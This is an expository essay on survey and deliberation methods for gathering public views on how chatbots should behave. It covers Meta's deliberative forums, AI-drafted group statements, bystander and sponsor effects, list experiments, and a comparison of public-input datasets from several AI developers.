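The pilot asked about AI in general, so it cannot show whether people criticise Claude less when Claude is the interviewer. They might, because someone who would soften a complaint to a company's employee may do the same with its chatbot, especially on the company's own website, where Anthropic held these interviews. But a chatbot has no feelings to hurt, and an annoyed user may enjoy criticising it. Anthropic also says that what it learns from its interviews helps shape how it builds Claude, so participants who know this have a reason to exaggerate.

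The interviewer's own behaviour is harder to notice. A developer trains its model to act on certain values, and the model may question those values less than others when it interviews people. For example, it might ask a participant who wants fewer refusals to consider the possible harms, but accept a request for more caution without a follow-up. If the same model then classifies the transcripts, it could repeat the slant. None of these experiments tested for such a slant, but it could feed back into the model's training.

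A developer could separate participants' reactions from the model's behaviour by randomly varying whether people see the developer's name and whether its model or another company's conducts the interview. Everyone would get the same main questions. A difference due to the name would suggest that people adjust their answers to the company, while a difference due to the model would suggest that the way it asks questions affects the answers. Human coders who don't know which model conducted each interview should then classify a sample of the transcripts. If their classifications differ from those of the developer's model mainly on criticism of the developer's product, at least part of the problem lies in the coding.

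## Asking people alone or after facilitated group discussion

An interviewer, whether human or AI, asks for people's reasons but usually offers none. In a facilitated discussion, people hear other participants' reasons before they settle on an answer. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to remember everything she tells it might reconsider after another participant mentions that he shares a tablet with his children.

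### What facilitation adds

Meta's public discussions about AI use deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A sample of the public fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the proposals in small groups without having to reach agreement, puts questions to experts who disagree, and fills in the same questionnaire again.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants met by video over a weekend to consider 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. Software moderated the groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not volunteered to talk, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the group through the agenda.

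Participants in the group discussions had more information and time than people who fill in a form alone. They also heard other people's reasons, and a moderator shared out the speaking turns. Between the two questionnaires, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and that experience alone could have changed some opinions.

A change between the two questionnaires does not show which of these ingredients was responsible, or even whether the forum was. People might have followed the news in the meantime, or answered differently because they had seen the questions before. A control group, which fills in both questionnaires but does not attend, lets researchers subtract such influences:

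effect of the forum = participants' change − control group's change.

The result still reflects the combined effect of the whole process, including the briefing material and the discussion. To separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing, researchers would need a third group that reads the briefing but never meets.

### What changed at the 2023 forum

The forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. They rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table's first four rows show the largest effect in each country, and the last two show why the control group matters.

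| Country | Proposal | Participants' change | Control group's change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| United States | Use past conversations without telling the user | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
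| Germany | Be as humanlike as possible without telling the user | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| United States | Let assistants respond in ways some people find offensive | −0.14 | −0.58 | +0.44 |

Discussion may not have reduced German participants' support for humanlike chatbots. Their support fell by 0.69 points, but it also fell by 0.50 points in the German control group, which had no discussion, and the difference could be chance. In the United States, the control group turned against offensive assistants while participants' views hardly changed. A fall in the control group's support accounts for about half of even the largest German effect.

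Chang and colleagues found statistically significant effects in 30 of 144 comparisons (36 questions in four countries), whereas chance would produce about seven. The most consistent changes concerned consent. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations in secret, and more supportive if users knew and could delete their history. Opinions changed least, with effects below 0.2 points in every country, on whether people may use a chatbot to help with their relationships only if the other person knows.

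Discussion shifted opinion in different directions in different countries. Relative to the control group, support for using a chatbot in a relationship without the other person's knowledge fell by 0.73 points in Brazil and rose by 0.45 points in Germany.

### Who turned up

These estimates assume that participants would have changed as much as the control group if they had stayed at home. This is uncertain because the control group probably included many people who, unlike the participants, would not have given up a weekend to attend. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, about a third of whom were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of them to the forum, and 39% came. Among those it assigned to the control group, 74% completed the second questionnaire.

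Weighting the results by age, gender and education does not remove this difference. Researchers usually avoid the problem by comparing everyone they invited with everyone in the control group. That comparison was not possible here because invited people who stayed away did not get the second questionnaire.

In Germany, participants and the control group already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before the forum. Five of the eight significant German effects were on those questions, and in all five the gap between the groups narrowed. For example, participants' rating of letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 3.8 to 4.3, while the control group's stayed at 4.8. The discussion may have softened participants' opposition, but if part of the initial gap was due to chance, the gap would have shrunk at the second measurement anyway (regression to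 the mean).

People in the same discussion group also influence each other, so their answers are not independent. If groups have m members whose changes of opinion have a correlation of ρ, then n participants provide only as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 (both numbers are invented), the 393 American participants would count as about 207. Chang and colleagues used ordinary t-tests, which do not allow for this, so some of their weaker effects may be chance.

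### Forums on AI agents and AI glasses

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals, while about 1,000 others formed a control group. Participants preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers rather than have it remember by default or ask them only once. After the discussions, fewer agreed that proactive agents are intrusive. Fewer also agreed that AI will make people feel less lonely, although agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen in Germany, Spain and the United States the year before.

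In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum for six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent needed approval before finalising anything. Someone who answers "no" on a form asking whether an agent should handle her money may mean "not without asking me", which she could explain in a discussion. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to learn about their culture by asking them rather than guessing from their location or language.

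A separate forum that month was about AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports results for 319 American participants. Opinion changed most on whether workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there. The proposal's average rating rose from 6.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and support rose from 63% to 80%. Opinion barely changed on whether the glasses should work out what to capture but ask permission first (5.57 before and 5.61 after). A control group also filled in both questionnaires, but the report compares the two groups only before the event, so the forum may not have caused all of these changes.

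The "ask first" proposal also shows that support can rise mainly because undecided people form an opinion. Support rose from 41% to 46%, but opposition also rose, from 29% to 33%, because the share who didn't know or gave no answer fell from 15% to 4%. Similarly, support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose by 8.7 percentage points, while the average rating did not change significantly. A developer who quoted only the support figures would wrongly suggest that enthusiasm had grown.

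All ten national samples from 2023 to 2025 became more positive about AI's impact on their own lives after discussion, by between 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. These figures are not adjusted for any change in the control groups, and some people may have felt warmer towards AI because they enjoyed an event that an AI company helped to organise. The figures also go out of date. In the United States, 50% were positive before the 2023 forum and 54% after it, compared with 38% before and 47% after the 2025 forum. Americans who had just discussed AI in 2025 were therefore slightly less positive than those who had not yet discussed it in 2023.

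Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes discussions held in October 2025 about the proposals in Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms. The participants were 202 people from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 people from Colorado, with a control group of 67. With only 52 participants, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Colorado group could reveal only large changes.

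### Group statements drafted by an AI

People can also respond to each other's reasons without meeting. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and whose name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a group might agree on. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
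2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts, which the members then rank themselves.
4. Members write critiques of the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.
5. Members choose between the original statement and the revision.

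One question takes about 15 minutes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the original experiments, which had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. That is a modest advantage over the 50% expected if people had no preference.

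Tessler and his colleagues (2024) found that groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, while groups whose members simply shared their opinions were not. Reading other people's views was apparently not enough. The draft statement, the critiques or the extra effort could each explain the difference. The team later repeated the experiment with a demographically representative British sample and got similar results.

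A group can accept a statement that is too vague to tell a developer what a chatbot should do. Suppose five people discuss whether a chatbot should explain the effects of a drug overdose. Two want it to refuse and two want it to answer. The fifth prefers a statement that it should "handle the subject with care", which the other four would accept as their second choice. The vague statement beats each alternative by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, a voting rule the system can use that is based on such head-to-head comparisons.

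Critics object to consensus as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the system's training data, target and voting rule all embody a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly agree, since they say designers could adjust the voting rule to give minorities more weight. In their experiments, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. A developer using the system to draft rules would have to decide whether it wanted this extra weight, and tell participants what it had decided.

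### Experiments that separate the ingredients

Much of the change in opinion that people credit to discussion may come from private reflection. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), the political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury of twelve people who considered the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' opinions changed more while they gathered information, which included visiting the site and hearing from experts, than during the discussion that followed. But one small jury can't settle the question, and gathering information first may have left less for the discussion to change.

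A randomised test inside a deliberative poll gives clearer evidence that the meetings themselves can affect people's answers. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes a poll in which participants from New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns discussed expanding an airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue first. The researchers surveyed everyone at the halfway point, so they could compare people who had already discussed an issue with people who had not.

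Discussion changed opinions much more on revenue sharing, an obscure issue, than on the airport, which was already prominent locally. Detailed questions about chatbots are probably more like revenue sharing.

Groups may also reach different moral judgements from their own members. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had people judge moral dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. In each dilemma, participants judged whether it was acceptable to violate a moral principle for the benefit of the greatest number. Groups accepted this more readily than their members did alone, either before or after the discussion. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, held online, and also measured lower anxiety during and after the discussion. They suggest that deciding together relieves some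 of the stress of breaking a moral rule.

If this carries over to AI, a group might let an AI agent deceive one person to protect several others, but its members might be stricter when answering alone shortly afterwards. The developer has to choose between recording the group's verdict and recording its members' later answers. Deliberative polls use individual answers. Citizens' assemblies usually produce joint recommendations, as in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on their local government's use of AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. An assembly could hold a private ballot some days later to check whether its members still support what they approved together.

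### Better-informed views or group pressure

Supporters of deliberation argue that it produces better-informed opinions, and the forum on AI glasses provides some evidence for this. The share of participants who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced models) rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what a hallucination is rose from 38% to 55%. But the share who could say what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%. Participants learned more about what the terms mean than about how the models work, which may be enough to judge a rule about recording strangers but not one about training data.

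Critics reply that people in groups also conform. At the 2023 forum, participants with and without experience of chatbots generally moved towards each other's opinions. They may have learned from each other or just wanted to get along, and the convergence alone does not show which. Collecting final answers in private reduces the pressure to agree, though someone who has defended a position in front of the group may still feel bound to it.

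Discussion can also push people apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs meet separately to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. Psychologists call this shift towards the extreme "group polarisation".

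Fishkin and his colleagues reasonably reply that deliberative polls mix people with different views and moderate the discussion. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong tendency for groups to polarise, become uniform or adopt the views of their more privileged members. Fishkin developed the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and an average near zero can hide large distortions in some groups. But a Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg and colleagues, published in 2019, also suggests that moderation helps. Like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they had a facilitator and discussion rules.

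Turn-taking also partly limits dominant speakers. More than 90% of participants in the forum on AI glasses agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part. But equal speaking time does not give people equal influence, since a fluent lawyer can be more persuasive in two minutes than a nervous speaker.

Moderator influence is harder to rule out. One in five participants in the same forum agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may have been thinking of its prompts to consider opposing arguments, which it is designed to give. Comparing groups can reveal a slant among human moderators, as it can among interviewers. But when the same software runs every group, any slant would push them all in the same direction. Randomly giving some groups a different moderator or briefing would reveal it.

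The organisers also have influence because they choose the proposals, and Meta, the developer, is one of the organisers. Independent advisers vetted the briefing material for the forums, but Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says that Meta's AI experts have begun research with the lab on using AI to scale up the discussions, and that Meta is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the data.

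The remaining objection is that people who have spent a weekend discussing chatbots no longer represent the public, however well the organisers chose them. Among Americans at the 2023 forum, opposition to secretly using past conversations rose from 36% to 52%. Supporters of such forums accept this because they want to know what the public would think with enough time and information. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people may judge policy proposals.

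The later figure suits a developer that wants considered judgement, but the earlier one better predicts how new users will react, because almost none of them will have attended a forum. A developer that publishes only the later figure should not describe it as what Americans think.

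## Asking in private or in front of one's community

In a deliberative poll, people argue in front of a group for a weekend, then fill in their final answers alone. Researchers can therefore decide separately who hears the discussion and who can learn each person's answer. An answer might reach an interviewer, relatives in the next room, other members of the group or the company that collects the data, and people may have different reasons to be careful with each.

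### Relatives within earshot

Survey organisations usually tell interviewers to speak to people alone, but this is often impossible. Smith (1995) reports in *The Impact of the Presence of Others on a Respondent's Answers* that someone else was present during 37% of interviews in a large American survey from 1994. A developer that interviews people remotely may not know who else is in the room.

Aquilino (1997), in *Privacy Effects on Self-Reported Drug Use*, analysed interviews with 2,417 adults under 46 in large American cities. The table shows how many people who lived with a parent or a partner said they had ever used each drug.

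| Drug | Relative | Relative absent | Relative present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | parent | 55% | 30% |
| Any illicit drug | parent | 61% | 43% |
| Marijuana | spouse or partner | 57% | 66% |
| Cocaine | spouse or partner | 20% | 32% |

Parents and partners had opposite effects. Aquilino attributes this to what the listener already knows and how much the answer affects them. A husband may well know that his wife once tried cocaine, so it would be awkward for her to deny it in front of him. Parents are less likely to know and more likely to be upset.

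Opinions are different because a listener cannot check them, so Aquilino expects people to say what a listener with a stake in the answer would like to hear. In his earlier study of married couples, people rated their marriage more favourably when their spouse was present. But they also reported more conflict and were more likely to say they had lived together before the wedding. By the same logic, a 19-year-old whose father is listening might say chatbots should tell parents when a young user is in trouble, then say the opposite when alone.

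These relatives were not randomly assigned to be present, and people whose relatives sit in on interviews may differ from other people. In Smith's data, married people expressed more traditional views about women's roles when their spouse was present, but the difference disappeared once he accounted for factors such as age, education and employment. A difference in views on premarital sex remained. In homes with a child aged six or over, 42% of people called it "always wrong" when such a child was present, compared with 33% when none was. Smith concluded that bystanders rarely change answers, and that the changes are usually small.

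Schröder and Schmiedeberg (2020), in *Effects of Partner Presence During the Interview on Survey Responses*, avoided most of this problem by comparing each person's answers across nine annual rounds of a German survey. People claimed to do a smaller share of the housework in years when their partner was present at the interview. The two partners' claims were also less likely to add up to more than 100%, so having a partner there may have made the answers more accurate.

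*Cultural Variations in the Effect of Interview Privacy* (Mneimneh, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2015) examined 22,070 interviews in nine countries. Other people's presence was related to how respondents answered sensitive questions about suicidal behaviour and their marriages, but not to whether they reported asthma, arthritis or high blood pressure. The effect on sensitive answers also varied with the country and with how strongly respondents felt a need to conform.

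A bystander's presence can shift answers in different directions even within one survey. Mneimneh, de Jong and Kelley (2019), in *Interviewer Variation in Third Party Presence During Face-to-Face Interviews*, report that someone else was present in 36% of interviews in a Saudi health survey. People were less likely to report having ever smoked if a parent or child was there, but more likely to report suicidality in front of a spouse or another adult relative. They were also less likely to endorse polygamy in front of a child or teenager. Applying a single correction to every answer would therefore not work for bystander effects either.

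The evidence closest to AI policy comes from a master's thesis by Goldstein-Greenwood (2021), which covers 47 countries. It found tentative signs that people are less willing to oppose government surveillance when someone besides the interviewer can follow their answers. Someone who fears that her remarks will get back to the authorities might be just as careful when asked whether a chatbot should report its users to the police.

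A private form may not remove the influence of other people in the room. In Aquilino's face-to-face interviews, some people answered the drug questions aloud and others filled in answer sheets that they sealed in an envelope. Of those who answered aloud, 58% reported illicit drug use whether or not a parent was present. On the answer sheets, the share was 65% without a parent present and 27% with one. Only about 27 people filled in the sheets with a parent present, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. In a later experiment with adolescents and young adults, a parent's presence had less influence when participants answered on a computer instead of on paper, perhaps because a screen is harder to read from across the room.

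Interviewers can often get more privacy if they try. Smith describes two surveys on sensitive topics whose strict rules cut the presence of third parties by almost half. In the Saudi survey, interviewers who thought the local culture did not respect privacy were less likely to interview people in private, so training should address their doubts about asking for it. When people take part remotely, the developer can at least ask them at the end who could overhear them, as Aquilino's telephone interviewers did, and compare the answers of people who could be overheard with those of people who could not.

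### Fellow members of a group

Members of a discussion group know that the others will hear their answers, so they might keep embarrassing things to themselves. Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, tested whether this happens with 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina. They randomly assigned 310 of the men to 40 focus groups and the other 40 men to individual interviews, and asked everyone the same open questions about health care.

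FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a summary by a colleague of the researchers, reports that all ten types of sensitive disclosure came up in more focus groups than interviews, and the difference was significant for four of them. Mental illness, for example, came up in 15 of the 40 groups and 6 of the 40 interviews. Two types came up only in groups.

This does not show that each man was more open in a group. A focus group had nearly eight members on average, so it had many more chances to produce at least one disclosure. If each member had been as likely to mention mental illness as a man interviewed alone (6 in 40, or 15%), the expected number of groups with a disclosure would have been

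40 × (1 − 0.85^7.75) ≈ 29,

about twice the number observed. The men may therefore have been less open in groups, though each also had less time to talk. The same white woman conducted the interviews and moderated the groups, and some men may have found it easier to talk to her with other Black men present.

FHI 360 notes that the result contradicts earlier research, but suggests that one man's disclosure may have encouraged others to disclose too. The topic could also matter. In another randomised comparison, female students revealed more about their feelings towards their bodies in individual interviews than in focus groups.

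Disagreeing with the group is also different from admitting something personal. In one study, women in online and in-person focus groups discussed how the Zika virus affected their views on abortion. In each of the two typed formats, someone contradicted an earlier speaker in five of six groups, compared with three of six video groups and one of six in-person groups. The samples are small, but the results suggest that developers should not treat a lack of objections in a face-to-face meeting as agreement. A typed discussion in which members cannot see each other might bring out more dissent.

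### Preference falsification

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. It is a form of social desirability bias, but Kuran was most interested in how it affects other people. When people hide a view, it looks rarer than it is, which gives others who share it a reason to hide it too. A norm can then survive even though most people privately dislike it.

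Small differences between people can decide whether such a norm collapses. Suppose five neighbours all privately think that a chatbot should answer teenagers' questions about contraception. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak up once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. All five end up saying it. But if the second neighbour instead needs to hear two people first, only the first speaks. A facilitator would record unanimity in one case and a lone dissenter in the other, although the private opinions are identical. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

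So one group's public answers may be a poor guide to those of another group with the same private views, which makes it safer for a developer to recruit several small groups than one large one. The developer could also have members write down their own position and guess everyone else's before they talk. If most members favour a rule but believe that most others oppose it, they may be misreading each other, and telling them so could change what they are willing to say.

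### Estimating hidden views with a list experiment

A list experiment, also called the item count technique, estimates how many people hold a view without asking anyone to admit to it. Suppose a developer wants to know how many people think a chatbot should write sexual stories for adults who request them. It randomly splits participants into two groups. Participants in the first group see four harmless statements, such as "chatbots should remember users' birthdays", and report only how many they agree with. Those in the second group do the same with a list that adds the sensitive statement to those four.

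If people in the first group agree with 2.1 statements on average and people in the second with 2.4, the sensitive statement must account for the difference:

share who hold the view = 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, or 30%.

Someone who answers "three" does not reveal which three statements they agree with. This protection fails for anyone who agrees with all five, so the harmless statements should include some that few people would accept together. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement does not change how they respond to the other four.

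Its main weakness is large sampling error, because the answers to the harmless statements add noise. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 members, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 3 points, and the list experiment would need about 19,000 participants to match it. If 20% of people admitted the view when asked directly, the developer could not be confident that anyone was hiding it.

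Researchers can reduce the noise by giving the same people the short list in one round of a survey and the long list in another. A study in *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys*, a special issue edited by Jann, Krumpal and Wolter (2019), did this. With 1,000 people whose two counts correlate at 0.5, the margin would fall to about 6 points. However, some people might notice the extra statement and become suspicious.

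Jann and colleagues point out that results from real list experiments are mixed. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) review studies that checked each person's answer against a record, and find that list experiments sometimes fail to make answers more accurate. The unusual format can confuse people or make the topic seem more sensitive.

Bursztyn and colleagues recommend choosing a remedy according to why people misreport. List experiments work best for people who worry about what others will think. People who fear a fine or losing a benefit need the strongest available guarantee of anonymity. For people who find a view hard to admit even to themselves, it may work better to ask what people like them think, or to word the question so that either answer seems acceptable.

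A list experiment also produces only an estimate for a whole group. A developer could use it to learn that a public consensus against a rule probably doesn't reflect people's private views, but not to collect the individual ratings that reward models are trained on.

### When a joint answer is the valid one

Asking in private may remove distortion, but it also assumes that individuals are the right unit to ask, which for some questions is itself a contested value. Suppose an Indigenous community has a ceremonial story that only certain members may tell, and a developer wants to know whether its chatbot may retell it. A private poll might find that 60% of members don't mind. If the story belongs to the community as a whole, being a majority doesn't give those members the authority to let the chatbot retell it.

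Many research protocols recognise this kind of authority. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles, which assert a community's right to own, control, access and possess data about itself. The CARE principles, which an international Indigenous network published in 2019, also include a people's "authority to control" its data. Under Canada's national research ethics policy, researchers should engage with an Indigenous community if a project is likely to affect its welfare, but community approval does not replace each participant's consent.

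Indigenous groups have applied similar ideas to AI. The 2020 "Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper", which grew out of workshops in Hawaiʻi, argues that communities should develop AI according to their own protocols and that no single Indigenous view can represent all of them. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It considers itself the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, so a company could not obtain the right to use them just by persuading individual speakers.

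Google DeepMind's STELA project, published in 2024, was an early attempt to ask communities how language models should behave. Its researchers discussed models' replies with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States and developed rules from what participants said. They concluded that such discussions can bring out norms people hold but have not put into words. The models have since changed a great deal, so the specific rules matter less now than the method.

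Members of a community can discuss a question and agree on an answer without that answer being the community's decision. A tribal council or a congregation may have common institutions and an agreed way to choose who speaks for it, but people who share an ethnicity or a gender may have neither. A developer that wants a joint answer therefore has to ask the community how it makes decisions, rather than recruit a dozen members and treat whatever they agree on as binding.

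The strongest reason for caution is that communities can silence their members. *Do Estimates of Women’s Control over Income and Decisionmaking Vary Across Nationally Representative Survey Programs?* cites research in Pakistan in which women whose interviews were overheard responded more favourably to wife-beating. It would be wrong to treat those answers as more valid because they matched what the listeners expected. Elders or religious leaders may also have their own interests in what a chatbot tells younger members.

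It seems reasonable to give priority to a joint answer when the rule concerns something the community holds in common, such as a ceremony, a language archive or how a chatbot speaks for the community about its beliefs, and to a private answer when the rule concerns one member's own conversations, such as whether a chatbot should help her leave a violent husband. Some rules concern both, such as whether a chatbot should discuss a religion's teachings with a member who has doubts. For these, the developer could ask for the community's position and, with the community's knowledge, also collect private answers. If the two differ, the developer should report both, because an average would represent neither the community's decision nor its members' opinions.

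### The developer as audience

Even when participants answer alone, the developer usually learns what they said. Survey researchers call it a sponsor effect when knowing who commissioned a survey changes people's answers. Bursztyn and colleagues note that people may adjust their answers to keep a good relationship with the researchers or improve their chances of future benefits. A participant who hopes for more paid interviews, for example, has a reason to speak well of the company's product.

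Promises of anonymity may not fully reassure people, and their doubts can be reasonable. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth together can identify 87% of the US population. People may hide a great deal when the consequences are serious. Bursztyn and colleagues also review a study of Ugandan businesses in which 85% of those that had evaded tax did not report it.

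Anthropic's privacy terms for interviews completed on or after March 23, 2026 show how much a developer can know about the people it interviews. The company collects their answers along with account data and details such as timestamps. It may combine the answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of how the same person uses Claude, and analyse repeat interviews together to see how someone's views change. Staff who need the data can see it, and the Trust and Safety team may review an interview if Anthropic's systems flag it under the usage policy. Anthropic may also share material with outside researchers or journalists, depending on the choices participants make during the interview.

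Linking the data could help researchers see how people's views relate to what they do with a chatbot, which the earlier pilot interviews could not. Aquilino's account of bystanders suggests that linking might affect reports of facts and opinions differently. Participants who think the company already knows how they use Claude have little reason to misreport it, but they might still soften their criticism because the company has a stake in what they think of Claude. Someone who has tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards has an even stronger reason to keep quiet, since a flagged interview could lead to a review.

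These concerns could also affect who takes part. Kreuter (2019), in *Sensitive Questions & Survey Mode*, cites research in which people who worried more about privacy were less willing to let researchers collect data from their phones. If the same people decline interviews with an AI company, the answers could understate public concern about chatbots that remember everything. This would be a selection effect, so better anonymity for participants would not fix it.

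A developer can measure both problems by changing who receives the data. It could invite half of a sample to an interview whose full transcript goes to the developer, and the other half to an identical interview run by a university that passes on only group totals. Each invitation has to say truthfully who will receive what, so that people know before they decide whether to take part. The developer can then compare how many people accept each invitation and, after adjusting for differences between those who accept, what they say. If people criticize the product much more in the university's interviews, the developer should probably stop collecting such answers itself.

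## Judging existing value datasets and public-input exercises by their medium

The best-known exercises on how AI should behave did not vary who received the answers. No exercise in the table below reports randomly assigning people to different media, so none can measure how its medium affected the answers. Knowing the medium still helps a developer judge what kind of answer each exercise collected.

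Two of these datasets and exercises are now mainly of historical interest. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* how they gathered PRISM in late 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had members of the public vote on rules that were then used to train an experimental chatbot. The newer exercises include Community Alignment, for which Meta collected a large set of choices between AI replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. OpenAI followed its collective alignment study with a dataset of people's reasons, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoVal*. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reviews Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions run by a non-profit. Anthropic's survey, the Public Record, has a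 counterpart in the AI interviews behind the company's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

| Exercise | Channel | Who asked | Alone or in a group | Who could observe | Sample | Use of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (2023) | web survey, then typed chats with AI models, rated on sliders | a form, for researchers led from Oxford | alone | the researchers; pseudonymous data are public | 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries | open research dataset |
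| Collective Constitutional AI (published 2024) | votes on written statements | a web app, for AI researchers | alone, but reading others' statements | the organisers; other participants saw the statements | 1,002 US adults | training an experimental model |
| Community Alignment (2025) | choice among four written replies, some with typed reasons | a form, for Meta | alone | Meta and its auditors; data are public | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | open dataset for training |
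| OpenAI's collective alignment study (2025) | ranking of four written replies, with typed reasons | a form, for OpenAI | alone | OpenAI; data are public | about 1,000 people in 19 countries | changes to the Model Spec |
| CoVal (2026) | ratings of written criteria | a form, for OpenAI | alone | OpenAI; data are public | the same 1,000 or so, and 982 people in a follow-up | scoring models; open dataset |
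| Global Dialogues (2025) | online discussion | AI-assisted facilitation | group | the organisers and other participants | over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | advice to AI companies and governments |
| Anthropic's interviews (December 2025) | chat on Claude.ai | Claude | alone | Anthropic; selected quotes are public | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | informing how Anthropic builds Claude |
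| Anthropic's Public Record (November–December 2025) | web survey | a form from the polling firm YouGov | alone | YouGov and Anthropic | 51,993 Americans | policy debate and further research |

In every row of the table but one, people answered alone. Their answers suit a developer who wants first reactions or private convictions, but they didn't have to defend their choices to the people those choices would affect.

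Annotators can also be observed while working alone. Meta's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour through a data-labelling platform, completed training and took attention tests. They explained 44% of their choices in writing, and human auditors checked the explanations. An annotator who expects this check may write down a more respectable reason than her real one.

Other researchers did later randomise whether people heard or read replies from PRISM, but with new raters and without the deliberately controversial conversations.

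### OpenAI's collective alignment study

To find out where the public disagrees with its Model Spec, OpenAI asked people to rank replies to prompts, without asking them to read the document. It recruited people who could read English, about a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which the best reply is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, three that OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions and one from its GPT-4o model. They could write their reasons in their native language.

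A reasoning model then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec. People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's ranking about 80% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance if the figure counts pairs of replies. But this measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced its reading, and that another model could give different results. A model that has learned what people like would make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

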